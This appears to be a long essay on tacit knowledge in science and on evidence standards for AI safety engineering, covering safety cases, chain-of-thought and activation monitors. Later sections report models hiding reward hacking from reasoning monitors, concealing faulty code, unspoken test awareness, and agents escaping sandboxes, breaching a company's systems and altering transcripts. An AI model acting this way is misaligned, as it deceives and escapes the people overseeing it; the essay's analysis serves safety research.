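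Scientists withheld some information deliberately. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Collins didn't claim that building the laser from articles was impossible, though. He mentions that one American laboratory had decided to follow an unusually detailed new article, with scale drawings and part numbers, and began by phoning its authors.

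### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In his book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- **Relational** knowledge is unwritten for no deep reason. Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not realise what the other person needs to hear.
- **Somatic** knowledge is bodily skill, such as balancing on a bicycle.
- **Collective** knowledge belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but deciding which loaves are acceptable depends on what other people accept.

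Collins argues in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, but not the third, as far as anyone can now foresee. The three usually occur together and feel alike to a learner, who in every case needs contact with someone who has the knowledge. Much of what the laser builders knew was relational, he adds, so the best-known study of tacit knowledge is largely about things that someone could have written down.

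### Could people forget how to build nuclear weapons?

A skill that exists only in people can die out with them. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that if nuclear weapons design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, anyone who wanted the weapons again would partly have to reinvent them.

The version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996) describes a 1942 plan for the Los Alamos laboratory that provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Within three years the technical staff numbered about 3,000, largely because steps that had looked like simple practical matters turned out to be hard. The article also draws on the spread of the bomb to other countries and on interviews with nearly 50 current and former staff of weapons laboratories. Designers said that their computer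 programs left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25% of the measured explosive yield was "pretty good". They used judgement to decide when to trust the programs. A new designer needed about five years to become useful, and one veteran had tried and failed to put the knowledge into a classified textbook.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge weaknesses in this evidence. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to stress what only testing could teach. They had also worked on sophisticated weapons, and a crude one might need less skill. Anyone starting again would also know that the task is possible, which the first builders did not.

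Dennis objects that a lack of tacit knowledge probably wouldn't stop a weapons programme, but would make it slower and more expensive and cause more early failures. Tacit knowledge also tends to get built into equipment. A common method of copying DNA once depended on a technician with "golden hands" in each laboratory, and now researchers buy a machine for it. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes another challenge, a secret American experiment in which three young physicists with no weapons background had to design a bomb using only unclassified material. They produced a design, but it stayed on paper, and much of the trouble at Los Alamos came from turning an idea into a working device.

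The two sides disagree less than the word "uninvention" suggests, because both expect a newcomer to lose time and neither thinks the loss would be permanent.

### Unwritten knowledge about model internals

Collins's first kind accounts for much of what steering and probing papers omit. The choice of token in the experiments by Davarmanesh and colleagues closely resembles the laser's wire. Taking the activations from two tokens earlier made most of the fears steerable. A paper that says only that the vectors came from "the end of the prompt" would omit the detail that decides the result. Papers also leave out failed attempts, which may end up in a forum comment, like the 2023 tests of steering with probe directions. They leave out data cleaning too, such as filtering out facts the model never knew.

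How to recover a detail missing from a paper depends on why it was left out. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, a study of crystal measurements, Collins (2000) distinguishes three kinds of missing detail: those that people conceal or have no space for, those that they don't realise others need, and those whose importance nobody has recognised. Software experiments have an advantage over physical ones here, because published code includes the layer and token used, whether or not its author thought they mattered. But code rarely records what the researchers tried and abandoned, or why they chose a setting.

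Little in this work resembles physical skill. The nearest equivalent is trained perception, such as noticing that a steered answer is going wrong before it becomes repetitive, or that a probe's score is so high that the probe has probably found a shortcut. People can turn some of this into explicit checks. For example, a program can count repeated words, and a second model can grade fluency. Checking for shortcuts is harder to automate because each dataset can have a different one, such as a final full stop or a question mark.

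Community knowledge includes which lines of work have stalled, which models behave oddly and whose results to trust. The crystal study shows how such trust forms. A team in Moscow had reported for about 20 years that sapphire keeps vibrating for an unusually long time once struck. They reported a quality factor of up to 4 × 10⁸, where a higher number means the vibration fades more slowly. Nobody in the West had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, and some Western scientists had doubts. In 1998 a group from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow. They didn't get a high measurement, but the care they saw there convinced them that the Russians were right. They stayed convinced through months of failure, even after a Russian colleague admitted that the crystal he had left with them was worse than he had said. In June 1999, with his help, they measured a quality factor of over 10⁸.

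Their trust proved justified, but we can't tell from one success how often this kind of trust is right. Until the outcome was known, trust in a wrong result would have looked the same.

### Writing it down

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has tried to write down this kind of knowledge in a guide to entering interpretability, another on writing papers, and a series of posts called *My Research Process*.

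The guides are most useful when they describe procedures. One exercise for beginners is to have a model write 32 happy and 32 sad prompts, compute a steering vector from their average activations at a middle layer, and have another model rate how happy the steered text sounds. The rating should go up, so beginners can tell whether they did it right. Nanda also suggests changing approach after two hours without learning anything, and moving to another problem after two or three dead ends. These limits help someone who has no idea how long to persist, but they are untested rules of thumb.

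Advice on writing papers helps explain why they leave so much out. Nanda recommends building a paper around one to three claims and cutting other findings or moving them to an appendix, because readers remember only a few sentences. After months on a project, researchers also find it hard to tell what a reader doesn't know, so Nanda asks for full technical detail somewhere in the paper. Some interpretability methods give useless results when misapplied, and the detail that would reveal the mistake may have seemed unimportant to the writer.

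The guides describe research judgement more than they teach it. *My Research Process* uses the term "research taste" for the intuitions behind open-ended decisions, such as which odd result to pursue. A good experimental design feels clean to Nanda, while a bad one leaves a shifting sense of uncertainty. A beginner who has never had these feelings can't use them to check a design. Nanda admits to not knowing how to teach experimental design except through experience, and strongly recommends finding a mentor. Recordings of Nanda doing research probably convey more than the guides, because viewers can pick up habits that Nanda wouldn't think to mention.

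The guides also record some community knowledge, such as which research topics were passing fads and which models to use. This part goes out of date fastest. For example, the newcomers' guide, last updated in September 2025, recommends the Qwen3 models, which already have successors.

Nobody seems to have tested whether people who read these guides do better research. Nanda reports that newcomers often publish a paper at a top conference after a few months in a mentoring programme, but the programme selects its participants and gives them weekly meetings with a mentor, so their success is weak evidence that the written advice helps. In the closest thing to a test, experts rated experiments by Wang and colleagues' AI system, which had a written library of methods and common mistakes, above those by a general coding agent. The two systems differed in other ways too, but the result suggests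 that at least some of this know-how is still useful when written down.

### Experience or selective memory?

People who defend unpublished experience as evidence can point out that someone who steers models every day reads far more outputs than a paper reports, including the failures that papers leave out, and sees each result within seconds. The laser and sapphire cases also show that unpublished knowledge can matter, since groups that had failed on their own succeeded after contact with people who had it.

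The TEA laser also provides the best argument for the sceptics. One design needed electrodes with a special curved shape. The laboratory that supplied the equations for the curve gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and one group found the job impossible. But Collins reports that another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one had used pieces of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked well. The experts could build the device but had passed on a false idea of what it required, and others may have lost six months and £2,000 as a result.

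Skilled people can easily make this mistake, because a working recipe shows only that the whole combination works. Finding out which parts matter requires changing them one at a time, and a practitioner with a working setup has little reason to do that. Mitra's 50 to 100 contrast pairs could be a recipe of this kind.

Memory distorts the record further. If a trick works in a share p of attempts, and a person remembers a share s of the successes and f of the failures, the success rate they remember is

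ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

If a trick works half the time, and a practitioner remembers 90% of its successes but only 40% of its failures, it will seem to work 69% of the time. Even a practitioner who remembers every trial can't tell how often the model would have done as well without the trick, which is what a control condition measures. Another post in *My Research Process* warns that researchers who aren't sceptical enough feel as though they are doing ordinary research.

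### When to trust an expert's intuition

Psychologists had a similar dispute about experts in general. Gary Klein had studied how firefighters and other professionals make good decisions quickly, and Daniel Kahneman had studied how confident judgements go wrong. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that an intuition deserves trust when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses and firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead can't. People can feel just as sure when they have learned nothing, so confidence doesn't show that an intuition is sound. The same expert can also have sound intuitions about one task and poor ones about another.

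Kahneman and Klein didn't study people who work on language models, so the ratings below are rough judgements.

| Practitioner's judgement | Regular clues? | Feedback | Meets both conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This steered text has become incoherent | Yes | Immediate | Yes |
| This strength is too high | Yes, in a familiar model | Seconds | Yes, until the model changes |
| This code has a bug | Usually | Minutes to hours | Mostly |
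| This probe has found a shortcut | Often | Only from tests on altered data | Only for people who run such tests |
| This phrase improves my prompts | Few | Fast but very noisy | No |
| This project is worth months of work | Some | Months | Rarely |
| This group's results will hold up | Some | Only when someone repeats the work | Rarely |
| The model itself uses this direction | Unclear | None from steering alone | No |

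Even the first row has a limit, because in the summaries that Braun and colleagues steered, the models began to invent facts before the text became repetitive. A practitioner who reads only the output gets no feedback about these errors, and so may learn to trust fluent text that is wrong.

Someone chatting with a model gets fast feedback but sees too few answers to tell whether a phrase in the prompt helped or the answer was good by chance. Years of experience can therefore strengthen a belief without making it more accurate.

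Intuitions about which projects to choose are hard to check because each person sees few outcomes. Nanda has supervised more than 20 papers, which is a lot for one person. But if someone correctly predicted the success or failure of 14 out of 20 projects, the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy would run from 48% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. *My Research Process* says that intuitions about single experiments improve much faster than intuitions about research strategy, and that people usually become confident well before they become right. Nanda recommends writing down predictions before seeing the results and reviewing them afterwards.

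The same approach can test a skill that a practitioner can't explain. Suppose a practitioner claims to sense when a probe relies on a shortcut. A colleague could train 50 probes, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to plant a shortcut in its training data, then show the practitioner the scores and some sample predictions. Someone guessing would get about 25 right, and would have less than a 2% chance of getting at least 33.

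## When may safety engineering rely on untested rules?

Safety engineers can reasonably rely on an untested rule if a mistake would do little harm and they would notice it quickly. Otherwise, they should test the rule first or have a backup that doesn't depend on it. Older industries worked this out over decades, partly through accidents, and AI developers are now borrowing their methods.

### Judgement in a safety case

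A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four parts of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a probe that screens prompts for cyberattack requests, the objective might be to let through at most one such request in 100. The argument would explain why the probe and its backups achieve this, and test results would be the evidence. The scope might be one version of one model, with prompts up to a certain length.

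Such a case may use engineering judgement. Feakins and colleagues note that both traditional safety engineers and AI safety researchers accept qualitative arguments. An engineer can therefore give a rule such as "read from the middle layers" as the reason for a design choice. Writing the rule down lets a reviewer see which conclusions depend on it and ask what happens if it is wrong.

No safety case removes all risk. In Britain, the standard is to make risk "as low as reasonably practicable", so the person responsible can stop when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Many industries also use risk assessments to set safety integrity levels, which specify how dependable a protection must be, and engineers then work out how to achieve them. Some engineers have long had doubts about these levels, but the levels do require stronger evidence where the danger is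 greater.

A safety case can also become a formality, which critics call "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues worry that this is happening to AI safety cases, since they tend to argue that a model is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine maker would also have to defend the design decisions made throughout the engine's development.

### What a good record proves

People often defend a rule by saying that it has always worked. Engineers make a formal version of this argument, called "proven in use", for components with a long service history. If a system has run n times without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate p is

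p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

So it takes about 3,000 uses without a failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. The formula assumes that future uses will resemble past ones, which is doubtful when the model changes. It also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If people notice only a share d of failures, the limit becomes roughly

p ≤ 3/(n × d)

Suppose a monitor has handled 10,000 conversations with no known miss. If every miss would be discovered, the monitor probably misses something in fewer than 0.03% of conversations. If only one miss in 100 would be discovered, that upper limit rises to 3%.

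### Safety practices without evidence

Many workplace safety practices have little evidence behind them either. The "Manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science" (2020), by safety scientist Drew Rae and several colleagues, argues that the field keeps producing theories and methods without properly testing them in real workplaces. It asks researchers to observe and describe how people actually work before prescribing changes.

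In a 2018 paper, Rae and colleagues use the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents and activities that organisations adopt in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. Clutter builds up because adding a safety rule is easier than removing one. Rae and Rob Alexander describe a related problem, "probative blindness", in which a safety activity gives people more confidence than its findings justify. One example is an audit that had little chance of finding a fault.

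Untested rules about language models carry the same risk. A team that always runs a probe before releasing a model may feel safer each time the probe finds nothing, even if nobody has checked whether it can detect the problem. As with any negative result, the team can test the probe by planting a known problem and seeing whether the probe catches it.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan traces how NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept a fault they knew about.

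The space shuttle's design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found erosion on one after the second flight in 1981, they analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, partly because each joint had a second ring as backup. O-rings were damaged on later flights too, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal. Vaughan calls this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the managers were following official procedures, so nobody felt they were breaking a rule.

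The record was weaker evidence than it seemed. By the formula above, 24 flights without a disaster are consistent with a failure rate of up to 12%. Those flights were also poor evidence about a launch much colder than any before it.

The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected that the data didn't show that cold caused the damage, since a flight at 75°F had damage too. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later testified that when asked to quantify his concern, he could say only that the cold was "away from goodness" in the data. Vaughan argues that NASA's engineering culture gave little weight to unquantified concerns. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

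Numbers that supported the engineers did exist. The presidential commission that investigated the accident compared all the flights, including those without damage. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones is

C(7, 4) / C(24, 4) = 35 / 10,626 ≈ 0.3%

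where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The true evidence is a little weaker, because the commission chose the 65°F line after seeing the data. But the comparison would have helped the engineers, whose discussion that evening concentrated on the flights with damage.

Neither the record of safe flights nor the engineers' unease was a proper test, but acting on the unease would have delayed the launch, while acting on the record risked the crew. It makes sense to let an expert's unexplained worry pause a launch for investigation, and to require much more than unexplained confidence to approve one. Similarly, a practitioner who suspects that a probe has found a shortcut shouldn't need quantitative evidence to get a day for testing it.

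### Leaving the written reasoning alone

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Developers use automated monitors to check it for signs of misbehaviour. A norm has developed among leading laboratories against penalising a model during training when its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. The stated reason is that the model may learn to stop mentioning the plan while still carrying it out.

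#### From caution to experiment

An OpenAI team led by Bowen Baker tested this in early 2025 by penalising a model's reasoning during programming tasks. A little pressure helped, but under too much pressure the model still cheated often and hid its intentions.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from several laboratories and institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). The paper explains that training that rewards only the final result puts no direct pressure on the reasoning to look good, so the reasoning may reveal things that the answer doesn't. Penalising the reasoning directly might make it a less faithful guide to the model's decisions. Penalising only the answer could have a similar but weaker effect, because some of the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

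Korbak and colleagues called for more research on how much pressure is safe, and warned that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone could rule out training methods that make models safer.

#### Google's accidental test

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were a form of reward hacking, or earning a high score without properly doing the task. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and not part of any production model.

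| Measure | Change during the run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement even though the cheating had increased.

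In a comparable run without the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in hacking, which might have happened anyway as training went on.

Google's result alone would be low-grade evidence for the norm. The grade starts high because there was a comparison run, but drops one level for imprecision, since there was only one run of each kind, and another for indirectness, since the run was small and outside production. Baker's team had already found the same pattern in a planned experiment with a different company's model, so imprecision is less of a concern for the two results together. They support the norm within limits, and the combined evidence is moderate-grade.

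One of those limits is that some training on the reasoning may help monitoring. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that was informative about their output, without telling them what a monitor was looking for. In a small model that had learned to conceal faulty code, a monitor reading the reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating before this training and 37.4% after it, with only slightly more false alarms. The evidence therefore supports a norm against penalising what the reasoning reveals more strongly than it supports a norm against all training on the reasoning.

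#### Two ways to use the norm

Laboratories were right to adopt the norm before they had much evidence. Following it means giving up one training signal. If they ignored it and the worry was correct, the damage would be serious and hard to detect, because the monitor would report fewer problems.

A safety case that relied on the norm would claim that a model's reasoning can be trusted because nobody penalised it, and the evidence for the norm doesn't establish that. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models had little control over what their reasoning shows. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Better base models also solve more problems without writing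 anything down. The November paper predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning, even though OpenAI describes monitorability as a core pillar of its safety cases.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion a year earlier. It says a robust safety case of this kind would need significant advances, including ways to find out what dangerous things a model can do without writing out its reasoning.

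### Monitors that read activations

If written reasoning becomes less informative, developers will depend more on reading activations. Anthropic has built a tool for this called a natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

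That training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, but they became more informative as it went on. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic's researchers checked such findings with independent methods, which is important because a fluent description can be wrong.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools of this type, but that the tools aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The need for such tools is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

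An unreliable tool can still be useful in production as a second check. Suppose the main defence misses 10% of problems, and a new monitor catches half of the problems that get past it. Together they miss 5%, while the new monitor alone would miss 50%. The benefit shrinks if both tend to miss the same problems, so engineers making a safety case should measure that overlap instead of multiplying the two miss rates.

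The order of the checks also matters. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, before a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. In any system where later checks cover only the cases the first one flags, they can't catch what it misses, so engineers need strong evidence that it misses very little. A probe that only adds cases for review can be much less reliable.

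### Matching the evidence to the stakes

These cases suggest a practical rule: the evidence required should rise with the cost of being wrong and with how long a failure would go unnoticed. Let q be the chance that a rule of thumb is wrong, c the cost per day while people rely on it, t the number of days before anyone notices, and B the effort saved by not testing. Relying on the rule without a test is worthwhile only if

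q × c × t < B

so the highest acceptable chance of being wrong is B/(c × t).

For example, an engineer might follow the rule that probes should read from the middle layers and save four hours of work by not testing other layers. The figures in this example are invented, and they express harm in hours of work, which is a crude measure.

| Use of the rule | Cost per day if wrong | Days until noticed | Acceptable chance of being wrong |
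|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 8 hours | 1 | 50% |
| A published claim | 4 hours | 250 | 0.4% |
| A deployed safeguard | 1,000 hours | 100 | 0.004% |

Exploratory work can rely on rules with low or very low grades. A researcher who wants to see whether a model represents some concept can start by probing the middle layer. If the probe does badly, trying another layer takes a day at most. Requiring higher grades would slow the work down for little benefit.

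When a researcher publishes a claim, other people may build on it for months before anyone repeats the work. The moderate evidence for middle layers doesn't come close to ruling out a 0.4% chance of error for a new model and concept. The researcher should try several layers and report them all, particularly if the claim is that the model does *not* represent something, since a poor choice of layer could produce that result.

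When a deployed safeguard misses an attack, the attack can look exactly like a harmless prompt, so the team may never notice the failure. No rule of thumb judged so far has evidence close to meeting the limit in the table. The team therefore has to test the safeguard directly, on the model and the kinds of input it will face, and repeat the tests when either changes.

Engineers can sometimes rely on an untested rule if they test the whole safeguard that uses it. Kramár and colleagues never tested their choice of the middle layer for Gemini, but they measured how many attacks the finished probes missed. A poor choice of layer would have shown up as a higher miss rate. This works only for conditions that the test includes. If the team had tested only short prompts, it would not have seen how badly averaging over all tokens fails on long ones.

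A team can also reduce the harm from mistakes. Regularly planting test attacks with known answers would shorten t, the time until someone notices a failure. If t fell from 100 days to one, the acceptable chance of error in the table would rise from 0.004% to 0.4%. A backup that works differently from the probe lowers c, because fewer of the probe's misses would do harm.

The formula isn't useful when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployment had even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity would be effectively infinite in a standard risk assessment. The acceptable chance of error would then be zero, which no evidence can guarantee. Someone still has to decide, and the safety case should record who decided and why.

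### When waiting is unsafe

Requiring proof before using a safeguard can also do harm, because often no other safeguard is available. Suppose ten harmful requests arrive each month and a monitor that catches half of them is ready now. Testing it for six months before switching it on would let all 60 requests through, while using it during the tests would stop about 30.

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, quotes OpenAI's report, which says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but that monitor wasn't running at the time. OpenAI was judging its own tool in hindsight, and the monitor's absence may have had nothing to do with a demand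 for evidence, but the case is still a good reason to run an imperfect monitor.

The same incident shows why such a monitor shouldn't be the only safeguard. The evaluator METR found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it assessed. The changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

An early monitor can also make things worse if people trust it too much. Suppose it catches half of the harmful actions, and a company responds by giving its agents twice as much access. If harmful actions also double, just as many get through as before. Korbak and colleagues warn about this kind of false security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.

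Engineers can deploy an unproven monitor early if they keep the existing protections in place and measure what the monitor misses. They should wait for much better evidence before using the monitor to justify giving agents more access.
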